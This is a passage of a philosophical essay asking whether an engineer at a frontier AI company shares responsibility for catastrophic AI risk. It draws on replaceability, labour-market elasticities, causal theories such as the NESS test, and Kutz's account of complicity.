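A buffer can be large and reliable without changing the expected effect. Suppose Richard keeps about 5,000 spare T-shirts at all times, but now prints another 100 whenever he has sold 100. A customer doesn't know the last two digits of the running total, so they have a 1 in 100 chance of causing him to print 100 more T-shirts. Their expected effect is back to one T-shirt, even though Richard wastes as many as before.

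The two versions differ in how far apart the thresholds are. If there is a threshold every 100 sales and the total could easily vary by 2,000, no shopper can tell whether one is near, and the average is the right estimate. If the next threshold is thousands of sales beyond any likely total, the average is badly wrong. Budolfson himself says the chance of tipping the outcome depends mainly on the expected distance to the tipping point. That seems correct, but it means a shopper can't infer much from the mere existence of spare meat.

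Slack can also excuse only a limited number of people. Budolfson quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who pointed out that the total effect of n people is what the first adds, plus what the second adds given the first, and so on up to the nth. If the ten-thousandth engineer adds nothing, some earlier ones must have added more than the average. An AI company might have so many staff that new recruits hardly matter, but its earlier recruits can't all have mattered so little.

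Budolfson also describes an odd result of judging people only by their own effects. Factory farmers could breed more animals and waste more meat so that no customer's purchase made any difference. Their customers would do nothing wrong by this standard, but only because the farmers had behaved even worse. An AI company could excuse its engineers in the same way, by hiring so many that no single engineer's work made a difference.

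### Does an AI company have enough slack?

Engineers cost much more to waste than paper T-shirts, so a company that employs 10,000 of them has a strong reason to find out whether the last thousand contribute anything.

The company will still have some slack. Researchers share a limited number of chips, for instance, so if Mira doesn't run her experiment, someone else can run the next one in the queue, and the company loses only the difference in value between the two. But it is hard for slack to shrink one researcher's effect by a very large factor. Suppose chips are so scarce that progress grows only with the fourth root of the number of staff. Doubling the staff would then speed up progress by 19 percent, and the last engineer would add a quarter of the average, or 10,000 expected deaths. For the last engineer to add only a thousandth of the average, doubling the staff would have to speed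 up progress by only about 0.07 percent, and a company that believed this would stop hiring.

Slack between the company's progress and the catastrophe is more plausible. Mira might spend a year making a chatbot respond faster, which could earn her employer a lot of money without bringing dangerous AI any closer. Her salary would then be poor evidence that her work affects the risk, even though it is good evidence that the work matters to the company. The average also hides differences between jobs, and some of the 10,000 staff probably contribute almost nothing to the danger.

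### Someone else would take the job

Replacement reduces Mira's effect in a different way, because someone else does the work. The philosopher William MacAskill made this point central to a theory of career choice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he asks which careers are best for someone who wants to do good, and leaves aside what anyone has a duty to do.

His example is a graduate called Sophie, who can work as a doctor for a charity on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away two thirds of it. If she takes the charity job, she might save ten lives a week. But charity jobs are competitive, and the runner-up might have saved nine, so Sophie's counterfactual difference is one life a week. Her donations are much harder to replace, because whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably give very little away.

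MacAskill estimates that a typical graduate would do about 40 times as much good by donating to charities as by working for one. He guesses that she could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would do in a charity job would happen without her. He adds in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than this.

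He then extends the argument to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and donates much of her pay. He says somebody else would otherwise have taken the job and produced at least as much carbon dioxide, which harms everyone a little wherever it comes from. So nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. He thinks even the likely victims of climate change would want her to take it if they understood the situation.

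A financial trader is a harder case, because two traders would make different trades and harm different people. Some people would be worse off because Sophie took that job, even if the total harm was no greater. MacAskill thinks taking the job can still be the better choice if she foresees the harm without intending it and does much more good than harm. He compares this to bombing a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that civilians nearby will die. He doesn't think saving 101 people would be enough if 100 others died as a result.

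In this respect Mira is more like the petrochemical engineer. The catastrophe she fears would kill everyone, so if another engineer takes her place, the danger doesn't move from one group of people to another.

The weak point is MacAskill's claim that there is no reason to think Sophie would produce more carbon dioxide than her replacement. Her employer presumably chose her because she seemed better at the job than the runner-up, and the job is to help produce oil. MacAskill relies on this difference when he says Sophie would save ten lives a week and the runner-up nine. In a harmful job, the better candidate does more harm unless she deliberately holds back. Whether a careful person would do the work more safely than a careless one is a separate question.

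MacAskill doesn't use replaceability to justify what he calls reprehensible careers, such as being a hit man or a concentration camp guard. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* objects that replaceability can't rule these jobs out, because it justifies being a hit man too if someone equally able is willing to do it. The post also doesn't accept MacAskill's reply that a morally sensitive person couldn't bring themselves to do such work. Many drug dealers probably tell themselves that somebody else would deal if they didn't, and Pablo Escobar built houses and schools.

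Richard Yetter Chappell suggested in the comments that replaceability can matter for a banker without excusing a hit man. The hit man violates somebody's rights directly, while the banker at worst contributes to harms that we might blame on the whole system. The post's author replied with a case in which ten hit men each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. This is a good reply to the idea that sharing a harm makes it acceptable. It doesn't settle whether Mira is more like the hit man or the banker, because she foresees that her work might help cause human extinction but doesn't intend to kill anyone.

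### The apology of 2015

MacAskill was president of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. In its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, the organisation admitted that its staff had sometimes oversimplified replaceability by suggesting that the direct effect of taking a job is typically near zero, and that they had used this claim to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. It apologised, mainly because it feared it had put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

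It still accepted the basic argument, but objected that people took "your effect is smaller than it looks" to mean they had no effect, when nobody had shown how much smaller it was. If the harm is very large, subtracting half of it still leaves a lot.

The organisation gave three reasons why the reduction is often modest. An employer may not find anyone else suitable at the same salary. Its first choice may be much better than its second. And when you take a job, the runner-up works somewhere else, so your choice also affects other employers. The organisation advised people to investigate their own case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

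The correction applies to good and harmful work alike. If an engineer thinks her capabilities work makes no difference because somebody else would do it, she needs a reason to believe her safety work isn't equally replaceable.

### Why replacement is partial

The runner-up's next job is the most important of these three points for Mira. Her employer might fill her post in a week by hiring an engineer from a rival, but then the rival has a vacancy. If the rival hires from a third company, the vacancy moves again. It disappears only when someone from outside the industry takes a post or a company leaves one empty. So if her company replaces her quickly, she learns little from that about the total number of people building frontier AI.

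That total depends on how employers and workers respond to pay. If Mira refuses to work on frontier AI, companies have one fewer engineer to choose from and have to offer slightly more to attract another. The higher pay draws some people in from other kinds of work, but it also makes some posts too expensive to fill. Economists describe these responses with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, S, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, D, is the percentage by which the number of posts falls. When one worker withdraws, total employment falls by

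D / (D + S)

If equally good engineers are in endless supply at the current salary, S is enormous and the result is close to zero, so replacement is complete. Replacement is also complete if companies insist on a fixed number of staff whatever they cost, because D is then zero. If only a fixed number of people can do the work, S is zero and nobody replaces her. If supply and demand respond equally to salary, the industry loses half a worker.

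### Mira's adjusted figures

Suppose Mira has a 90 percent chance of being replaced by someone 95 percent as productive. A 90 percent chance means that supply is nine times as elastic as demand. In expectation, the replacement does 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, of her work. That leaves 14.5 percent of her effect, or 5,800 expected deaths. Of these, 4,000 come from the chance that nobody replaces her, and 1,800 from the replacement being less productive.

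If slack also makes her a thousand times less likely than average to matter, about six expected deaths remain. The results are sensitive to each assumption:

| Mira's replacement | Share of her effect left | Expected deaths | Expected deaths if slack also divides her effect by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, and equally productive | None | 0 | 0 |
| 99% likely, 99% as productive | 2% | 800 | 0.8 |
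| 90% likely, 95% as productive | 14.5% | 5,800 | 6 |
| 50% likely, 95% as productive | 52.5% | 21,000 | 21 |
| Nobody | 100% | 40,000 | 40 |

All of the figures depend on the assumed 5 points of added risk. The share of Mira's effect that remains after replacement depends on the labour market, on how much better she is than the person who would do the work instead, and on timing. If she resigns halfway through a project, her employer has to find and train someone. Six months without a replacement, out of five years, would raise the estimate from 5,800 to about 9,200. If she turned the job down, the runner-up might still be available and the gap would be shorter.

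Mira's replacement could also be more productive than she is. If someone 5 percent more productive were certain to take her place, she would save 2,000 expected lives by staying, because she would get slightly less done.

The factor of 1,000 is the least secure part of the calculation, because even a small doubt about it changes the result greatly. If there is a 10 percent chance that slack doesn't reduce her effect at all, her expected effect after allowing for replacement is about 585 deaths. With a 1 percent chance, it is about 64.

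Mira also shouldn't assume that both reductions apply. A company is less likely to fill a post that makes so little difference, unless its managers don't know where the slack is. With a thousandfold reduction for slack and no replacement, the figure is 40 rather than 6.

The difference between these figures affects what could justify the job. If a $5,000 donation to a good charity saves a life, an engineer who followed MacAskill's advice could offset six expected deaths by giving $30,000, but would need to give $29 million to offset 5,800.

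### Pay and scarcity at the top

AI companies' bidding for researchers suggests that some are very hard to replace. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta that month, denied getting such a bonus. But companies were clearly willing to pay a few people far more than an ordinary engineer earns.

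Such offers are hard to explain if a replacement would be 95 percent as productive. Suppose a company pays a researcher $10 million a year when it could hire someone 95 percent as productive for $1 million. The missing 5 percent would have to be worth at least $9 million a year, which makes the researcher's whole output worth at least $180 million. Either the work is extraordinarily valuable or the replacement would be well below 95 percent as productive. A company might also overpay to keep someone away from a rival, but then it thinks the person would make a difference to the rival.

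Most of the 10,000 staff don't get offers like these. If a few people are responsible for most of the important advances, the average overstates everyone else's effect. Suppose 100 of the staff account for half of the 400 million expected deaths. Each of them then accounts for 2 million on average, and each of the other 9,900 for about 20,000. If Mira is one of the 9,900, the same 90 percent chance of a replacement who is 95 percent as productive reduces her effect to about 2,900 expected deaths.

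It is difficult to know whether even the leading researchers were irreplaceable. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A little over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. This is evidence that others could repeat the work, which is easier than doing it first. DeepSeek finished R1 after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, and without that demonstration, companies might have taken much longer to put serious money into it. OpenAI's researchers may therefore have sped up the development of such models by more than the few months between the two releases.

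### Can AI replace the researchers?

Mira's replacement might also be an AI system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

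Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same autumn, similarly found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to automate its own jobs by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet automate those jobs.

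The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has since called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the October finding unless a lot changed in a few weeks or he meant help with particular parts of the work. The safety report is better evidence about the overall pace, because assessing that pace was its purpose.

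Partial automation doesn't necessarily make Mira less important. If agents do half the tasks and the project can't finish without the other half, the people who do the other half still determine how fast it finishes. Suppose AI tools double everyone's speed, so that 10,000 people finish in two and a half years instead of five. Mira's absence would then delay them by a little over two hours instead of about four and a half. If safety research continued at its old speed, her unadjusted figure would halve to 20,000 expected deaths. If AI doubled the speed of safety research as well, each hour of delay would matter twice as much and the figure would return to 40,000.

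Once an agent can do Mira's whole job, her employer could replace her within minutes. With a 99 percent chance of a replacement 99 percent as productive, her effect would shrink from the original 40,000 expected deaths to about 800. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on those research tasks in seven months, so Mira may be much easier to replace in a few years than she is today. But if her work now makes those agents arrive sooner, that is also one of her effects, even if her absence would make little difference afterward.

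## Can someone contribute to a harm without making a difference to it?

Suppose every adjustment comes out in Mira's favor. An equally good engineer would take her place tomorrow, so her work makes no counterfactual difference. If the catastrophe comes, she may still have helped cause it, because that depends on what actually produced the outcome rather than on what would have happened without her.

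*Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) uses a standard example to separate these claims. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. If she hadn't, Billy would have thrown one a moment later and broken it. The breakage didn't depend on Suzy, but she still broke the window. Billy didn't, because he never threw anything. Mira is in Suzy's position, and her would-be replacement is in Billy's.

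Mira's conclusion assumes that one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers usually take cases like Suzy's to show that this definition is wrong. Someone could defend it by describing the harm in more detail. Without Mira, perhaps a slightly different catastrophe would have happened, so the exact one that occurs does depend on her. Gunnemyr objects that this defence would also make people who fight a harm count as causes of it. If you run a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air, you change which storms occur, so you would be a cause of those storms. A campaigner who delayed a fatal AI system by a day would likewise be a cause of the catastrophe.

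### The NESS test

The legal theorist Richard Wright proposed a better definition, on which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS for short. Something is a cause of an outcome if there is a set of conditions that meets four requirements:

1. The set includes it.
2. Everything in the set actually happened, and did so before the outcome.
3. The whole set was enough to produce the outcome.
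4. The rest of the set would not have been enough without it.

Wright's example is a house that burns down when two separate fires merge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither was necessary. But each fire, together with the wind, the oxygen and the dry timber, forms a set of conditions sufficient to destroy the house, and the set would not be sufficient without that fire, so both fires are causes.

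Suppose there are five AI companies, A to E, and any three of them racing is enough to cause a catastrophe. All five race, and the catastrophe happens. If A had stayed out, the other four would still have caused it, so A wasn't necessary, and neither was any other company. But A, B and C together were enough, and B and C alone would not have been. A is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and so a cause. The same reasoning applies to each of the other companies, so all five are causes.

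A counts as a cause if it is necessary to at least one sufficient set, even if it is unnecessary to larger sets, such as all five companies together. Adding a bystander to a sufficient set doesn't make it a cause. If we add a maker of accounting software to A, B and C, the four firms are sufficient, but A, B and C are also sufficient without it.

The test applies to individuals too. Suppose each company has 2,000 technical staff and needs 1,200 of them to stay in the race. A group of 1,200 people from each of companies A, B and C, including Mira at A, is enough to cause the catastrophe. Without Mira, the group has one person too few to keep A in the race, and the two remaining companies aren't enough. So Mira is a cause, provided her work is the kind that helps keep her company in the race.

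It is harder to say why this should matter to her. Tiefensee argues in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference* that overdetermination doesn't excuse people, using a close relative of the NESS test from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. But *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions*, a 2015 post on Chappell's blog, accepts that surplus votes for a winning party help cause its victory and still questions whether this matters morally. Parfit could say the same, since he thought that unnecessary acts harm nobody in the sense that matters.

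An example from Gunnemyr supports the doubters. A railway engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives late, just as it would have on the left-hand track. By the NESS test, flipping the switch helped cause the late arrival, because without it the conditions on the right-hand track would not have been sufficient for it. Yet the delay gave the engineer no reason to leave the switch alone. Similarly, if Mira moves a training run from one data center to another and the same model is ready on the same day, her decision is a cause of whatever the model does, but the model's danger gives her no reason to leave the run where it was.

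A person can therefore be a cause of a harm without having done anything to advance it. Gunnemyr thinks a person has reason to act otherwise only if their action would advance the harm, although being involved in the harm's history also matters to whether we can blame them afterward.

The test also requires an outcome to work backward from, and Mira has to decide before she knows what the outcome will be. On the stipulated numbers, the race will probably kill nobody, in which case she won't have been a cause of any deaths.

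### Helping

Nefsky offers a forward-looking account in her 2017 paper *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*. She observes that many people vote because they think their vote helps elect their candidate, though they don't expect it to decide the result. If someone points out that their vote won't make a difference, they tend to switch to another justification, such as civic duty. Nefsky thinks their original reason was correct.

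However, she doesn't think every cause helps. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo recounts her example of a driver whose parking meter is paid up until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, but who puts in more money anyway. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't write a ticket. The extra money is part of the reason they don't, but it was superfluous, because the driver was never in danger of getting a ticket for lack of money in the meter.

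Nefsky's definition starts from an act that could be part of what causes some outcome. Such an act could help to bring the outcome about if and only if, at the time of acting, the outcome might still fail to occur, at least partly because too few people act in that way. Gunnemyr unpacks this into four conditions:

1. The act could be part of what causes the outcome.
2. It is possible that the outcome will occur.
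3. It is possible that it will not occur.
4. It is possible that it will not occur at least partly for lack of acts of this type.

"Possible" here covers the possibilities we should take seriously when deciding what to do, including other people's choices. It depends on what could actually happen, not on what the person believes could happen. The fact that an act could help bring about an outcome is a reason to do it if the outcome is good and a reason not to if the outcome is bad.

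All four conditions hold in the five-company race while the companies are still free to stop. Company A's work could be part of what causes the catastrophe. The catastrophe might or might not happen, and one way to avoid it is for fewer than three companies to race. So A has a reason to stop, even if the other four carry on and A's exit changes nothing.

According to Asker's *The problem of collective impact* (2023), Nefsky thinks the strength of this reason depends on how serious the outcome is, how large a causal contribution the act could make, and how open the outcome is, with the reason strongest when the chances are about even. For Mira, the outcome could hardly be more serious, but her contribution is tiny.

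Asker argues that this creates a problem for Nefsky, who complains that expected value often yields reasons too weak to outweigh a little pleasure or convenience. A small chance of making a small contribution could give a reason that is just as weak. With climate change, for instance, regulation and new technology may matter far more than anyone's decision not to drive. AI might be similar, if the outcome depends much more on governments than on how many engineers resign. Nefsky could reply that an act that helps makes actual progress toward the outcome, whereas an act with a small chance of being decisive probably does nothing. Asker answers that raising the probability of an outcome is also a kind of progress. I find this convincing. If helping is supposed to give a stronger reason than the corresponding expected difference does, Nefsky needs to explain why.

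It is also unclear which acts count as the same type. Gunnemyr imagines owning an antique steam car that runs on fossil fuel. There are too few steam cars for the climate to depend on them, so if the act is "driving a steam car", the fourth condition fails and the owner has no reason to leave it in the garage. If the act is "driving a car that burns fossil fuel", the owner does have a reason. Mira could make the condition fail in the same way by describing her job as "tuning optimizers on the fourth floor". But if we describe it broadly as "working for an AI company", the company's cook also helps to cause the catastrophe. The sensible description picks out the work that helps bring about the catastrophe, but to give that description we must already know what helping to bring it about involves.

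### What if the others were machines?

Fanciullo's objections go deeper, because he doubts that helping gives anyone a reason to act at all. He adapts Parfit's story of the thirsty men. You have a pint of water, and the only other source is a machine that will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. If it releases them, nobody will notice your pint, and if it doesn't, your pint is far too little to relieve anyone, so pouring it in seems pointless. Yet the men might get relief, and they might fail to get it partly because there is too little water in the cart, so Nefsky's conditions seem to hold.

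She could reply that the fourth condition concerns a lack of *acts*, and machines don't act. Fanciullo then replaces the one machine with 9,999, each of which may or may not release a single pint, with the same odds as the original altruists. If machines can't act, then on her view you no longer have a reason to pour your pint, even though it would have the same effects as before. You would have no reason even if everyone else on Earth were in the desert and would die without the water.

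In another version, the other people don't care about the men, but they are standing on a slippery floor and may fall and spill their water into the cart. Spilling is arguably an act, though an accidental one, so on Nefsky's view you have as much reason to pour as you would among altruists. Fanciullo finds that less plausible. He doesn't commit himself to your having a reason to contribute, but he suspects that if you do, it has something to do with what the others intend.

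Replacing people with machines is no longer far-fetched in Mira's field. If AI agents took over her 9,999 colleagues' jobs and were just as likely as those colleagues to continue the work, it would be strange if Mira lost her reason to stop just because software can't act.

The single machine has a counterpart too. Suppose governments are about to decide on a treaty that would stop all of Mira's colleagues at once. If they sign it, she can't build anything dangerous alone, and if they don't, her colleagues are more than enough without her. The outcome is open, but her work makes no progress toward it either way. An open outcome therefore isn't enough to give her a reason. It also matters whether her colleagues could stop one by one, so that the number still working might end up close to the number needed.

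### Making the harm more secure

Gunnemyr and the philosopher Caroline Touborg handle this better. They agree with Nefsky that an act can matter without being decisive, but they explain this in terms of how *secure* an outcome is. If an outcome occurs, its security is the distance from the actual situation to the nearest relevant possibility in which it doesn't occur. If it doesn't occur, its security is negative, and the more that would have to change for it to occur, the lower its security is.

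On their account, you have a reason to do one thing rather than another if you could do either, and doing the first makes a better outcome more secure and a worse, incompatible outcome less secure. These reasons are always comparative. Mira might have a reason to work half-time rather than full-time, but no reason to work half-time rather than resign.

In the five-company race, we can measure the distance by counting how many companies would have to change course:

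| Companies racing | Does the catastrophe happen? | Changes needed to reverse this | Trios sufficient for the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 3 would have to leave | 10 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 would have to leave | 4 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 would have to leave | 1 |
| 2 | No | 1 would have to join | 0 |
| 1 | No | 2 would have to join | 0 |

If company A leaves when all five are racing, the catastrophe still happens, but only two more companies would have to leave to prevent it, instead of three. A's exit makes the catastrophe less secure and survival more secure, so A has a reason to leave, and so does each of the others.

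Mira's own exit has a much smaller effect. To prevent the catastrophe, three companies would have to drop out, and each would need to lose 801 of its 2,000 staff, or 2,403 people in total. After Mira resigns, 2,402 more would still have to leave.

Security also gives the right answer about Fanciullo's single machine. Whether or not you pour in your pint, only the machine's decision would have to change for the men to get relief. Pouring doesn't bring relief any closer, so you have no reason to pour. For the 9,999 machines, Gunnemyr and Touborg can say that your pint does count, as long as we treat each machine's release as something that could go either way.

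They also have a counterexample to Nefsky. You and Sally are on a game show, on opposite sides of a wall. You each win a million dollars if you both raise your hands or both keep them down, and otherwise you get nothing. You both raise your hands and win. On Nefsky's account, you also had a reason to keep your hand down, because that could have helped if Sally had kept hers down. But Sally raised her hand, so keeping yours down would have lost you both the money. On the security account, which starts from what Sally actually does, you had no such reason.

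Another advantage is that no single act has to make anything worse. Gunnemyr and Touborg compare this to flying into a cloud. There may be no exact point at which the plane enters the cloud, but the passengers can still be sure they are getting closer to it. This could help Mira if she worries that the public will gradually lose control over AI, a case in which expected value might give her no reason to leave. Wherever we draw the line between keeping and losing control, if she leaves, one fewer resignation is needed from others to keep it.

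### How much can such a small contribution weigh?

Mira could accept all this and say that a change from 2,403 to 2,402 is too small to care about. Katz, who writes about consumers buying from companies that do wrong, argues that a purchase contributes causally to the harm even when the harm is massively overdetermined. Katz needs this claim because buying something doesn't look much like joining a group's action, so it is hard to see how else a customer could be involved. If Katz is right, having thousands of other contributors doesn't cancel Mira's contribution, though it could still matter very little.

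Parfit's trapped miners are a good test of how much added security matters. Four rescuers are enough to save a hundred miners, and you can either join them or save ten people elsewhere. If you join, two of you would have to step off the platform before the rescue failed, instead of one. This makes the rescue more secure, so on Gunnemyr and Touborg's account you have a reason to join. But if the four are completely reliable, you should still save the ten, and you should go even if you could save only one. So when there is no chance that anyone will need the added security, it must weigh less than a single life, even with a hundred lives at stake.

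The reason to join gets much stronger if one of the four might step off, but expected value already accounts for that. I suspect this explains much of the appeal of security. In one of Gunnemyr and Touborg's own examples, two engineers at a nuclear plant each press a button, and either button is enough to shut down a failing reactor. Both seem to have had a reason to press, but we normally want two people to press because one button might not work or one engineer might hesitate.

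Gunnemyr and Touborg would answer that they set out to show only that each person has *some* reason to hold back, which is enough to refute someone who sees no point in doing so. They also admit that this reason disappears if we treat everyone else's choices as fixed. They think we usually shouldn't, because other people can choose differently, and because a theory based only on what one person can change leaves out what people can change together.

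That seems a fair defense of a modest claim. It means Mira can't say she has no reason to leave. But if she really made no difference in expectation, the remaining reason would be so weak that her family's need for her salary could easily outweigh it. If leaving would save even a few lives in expectation, those lives would matter far more than the change in security.

### Before and after the outcome is settled

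Mira's position depends largely on timing. While the companies can still stop, the catastrophe is open in Nefsky's sense, even if Mira can't change the outcome by herself. She may be right that the other 9,999 are enough to cause it, but the outcome isn't settled, because they can resign too, their employers can slow down and governments can step in. At this stage, Mira could help bring the catastrophe about, and her work makes it slightly more secure. If it happens, she will probably also have been one of its causes by the NESS test.

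Now suppose that companies A, B and C have released systems that nobody can recall, and that these will kill everyone within a year. Mira works at E, whose model is unfinished. She cannot help, in Nefsky's sense, to cause the catastrophe, because it is now inevitable. She also cannot make it more or less secure, because there is no relevant possibility in which people survive. She therefore has no reason to stop work on either account.

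She may not even be a cause. E is like someone who poisons a man's tea, only for somebody else to shoot him before he drinks it. Gunnemyr points out that the NESS test can go wrong in cases like this. The poison was in the tea, the man was about to drink it, and that would have been enough to kill him, so the poisoner seems to count as a cause of his death. To avoid this, defenders of the test have to require that the sufficient set of conditions actually brought about the death. E's model would then not be a cause, although E might still have contributed earlier, for instance by frightening A into releasing its system too soon.

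If Mira had worked at A instead, her past work would be among the causes, and resigning now wouldn't change that.

People can easily declare an outcome settled too early. Nefsky notes that some serious climate harms will occur whatever we do, but their severity depends heavily on future emissions. An AI catastrophe could be partly settled in the same way. One dangerous model might already be public while people could still prevent a worse one, and every argument that applied before would still apply to Mira's work on the worse one. To call the outcome settled, she would need to show that nobody's future choices could improve it, which is much harder than showing that her own choice couldn't.

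Many people feel that there is something wrong with joining in a harm even when the outcome really is settled. Nefsky thinks the last of Parfit's thousand torturers has some reason not to turn the dial, although the victims will suffer just as much if he refuses. Her account of helping can't explain that reason, because his turn of the dial is superfluous.

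## Is taking part wrong even when it changes nothing?

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz's theory would explain why the last torturer should refuse. He thinks people are accountable for what a group does because they chose to take part in it, whether or not the result depended on them.

In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) warns that individual accountability is disappearing. The worst harms of modern life come from people acting together, and individuals rarely make a difference to them. If people were accountable only for the effects of their own actions, no individual would be accountable for these harms, and neither would any group, since groups consist of individuals.

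### The bombing of Dresden

Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, reports from a talk by Kutz that a thousand aircraft with 8,000 crew started a firestorm that killed about 35,000 civilians. Knapp, writing on the history of the bombing campaign, puts the deaths at 25,000, but the argument doesn't depend on the number. If 999 aircraft had flown, just as many people would have died. Each airman could truthfully say that he made no difference and had no control over the outcome.

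Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the others do as well as for their own acts, regardless of how much difference each of them made. Most people instead assume that someone is accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened.

The principle needs an account of taking part, and Kutz bases his on participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something a group does. In Nefsky's example, a group is building a sandcastle. You take part if you fill a bucket with water so that the group can wet the sand, but not if you fill it to pour over someone's head. Kutz calls someone who takes part an inclusive author of the result, one of the people who can say "we did it".

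Levine doesn't think anyone should accuse the individual airmen of homicide. But he thinks they have a lasting moral connection to the fire that someone at home in Iowa lacks, and that this connection calls for regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny. We would think badly of an airman who said he didn't care about the dead because just as many would have died without him.

### Accountable, but at fault?

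This describes what people owe after a harm, but Mira wants to know whether to go to work tomorrow. Nefsky makes this point with one of Kutz's own examples. Two friends go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. Kutz thinks the friend who fetched the drinks owes the gardener some response, perhaps an apology, because the two were picnicking together. Yet that friend did nothing wrong, so people can be accountable for a harm without having had any reason to act differently.

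Kutz's defenders can reply that the friend could not have expected the damage, whereas the airmen knew what bombs do. If you can expect a group to do harm, they can say, you shouldn't join it, because joining makes the harm partly yours. Nefsky thinks people's intuitions will differ here. She asks why being an inclusive author of a harm should make your act wrong if the act adds nothing to the harm, when it might only make you accountable without fault, as the friend was.

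We can test this by changing the picnic example. Suppose the friend sees the blanket on the crushed flowers, knows that they are past saving, and sits down to eat anyway. Many people would think this was at least a little wrong, though the flowers are no worse off. If they are right, joining in can be wrong in itself. But the example doesn't show that it is *seriously* wrong, and Kutz's theory gives no way to calculate how wrong it is.

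### Inside one company

The theory easily applies to Mira as a member of her company, because the staff share a project, she knows what it is, and she goes to work to do her part in it.

She could object that she only adjusts a training process and that managers decide what the company does with the model. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* discusses two of Kutz's examples of employees who try this defence. One is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some go into land mines. Kutz thinks he is complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he doubts its aims. The other is a pacifist who works in a university lab on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her behaviour makes sense only if she intends to contribute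 to the larger project, and that the best explanation of her disclaimer is that she already accepts she is implicated.

Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, since some people can deceive themselves well enough to live comfortably with such a story. She would look instead at the rules and aims that define the job. A basketball player can commit a foul and still be playing basketball, but he can't if he rejects the rules altogether. The purpose of Mira's job is to make the next model more capable. She may privately hope it fails, but she can't do the job properly without working towards its success. This is a stronger answer than Kutz's because it doesn't depend on what Mira tells herself.

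### Between rivals

Mira, however, is worried about the race, in which several companies are trying to beat each other. Kutz's theory requires people who each intend to do their part in something they do together, and whose ideas of what they are doing overlap. Two boxers might meet this condition, because each wants a match as well as a win, and neither can have a match alone. An AI company doesn't need opponents in this way. If all its rivals closed tomorrow, it would keep building AI and would welcome the extra time.

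In a later chapter, *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz calls harms without a common project "unstructured". His main example is pollution, where he accepts that the Complicity Principle lacks its usual basis because polluters don't intend to take part in a collective act of polluting. Levine adds the Washington Beltway, a motorway where everyone drives too fast and about one person dies each day. The drivers aren't speeding together in Kutz's sense, and a driver who slowed down alone would make the road slightly more dangerous.

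So Mira takes part in her company's work but probably not in "the race". This creates a difficulty for Kutz. Suppose again that five companies are racing and that any three would be enough to cause the catastrophe. The Complicity Principle makes Mira accountable for the harm that her company, A, does, whatever difference she makes to A. But A makes no difference either, because the other four would cause the catastrophe without it. Kutz can't solve this by saying that A takes part in a larger joint act, because there isn't one. He needs another reason to say that A does harm, and the NESS test provides one by counting A as a cause of the catastrophe. But by Parfit's test A harms nobody, so there is no harm for Mira to be accountable for.

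The theory therefore works best together with a causal account of what each company does. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* goes further and requires each responsible person to be causally involved, which it argues is possible even when a harm is overdetermined. In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) rejects this requirement for accomplices to crimes, arguing that their help need only have been capable of contributing. Mira's work probably meets both standards, so she doesn't have to choose between them.

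Kutz also suggests that people can participate in a harmful "way of life" without a joint project. AI researchers arguably share a way of life, because they move between the companies, read the same papers and compare their models on the same tests. But many students and customers share it too. Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, objects that such loose ideas of complicity would forbid almost everything, because nearly every product travels by lorry or ship and so depends on oil companies that routinely violate people's rights. Kutz's stricter idea of participation, which requires a joint project, avoids this problem but doesn't cover the AI race.

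### When the company means well

The airmen at Dresden intended to bomb a city, whereas Mira's company intends to sell useful software and perhaps cure diseases, but imposes a risk on everyone in the process.

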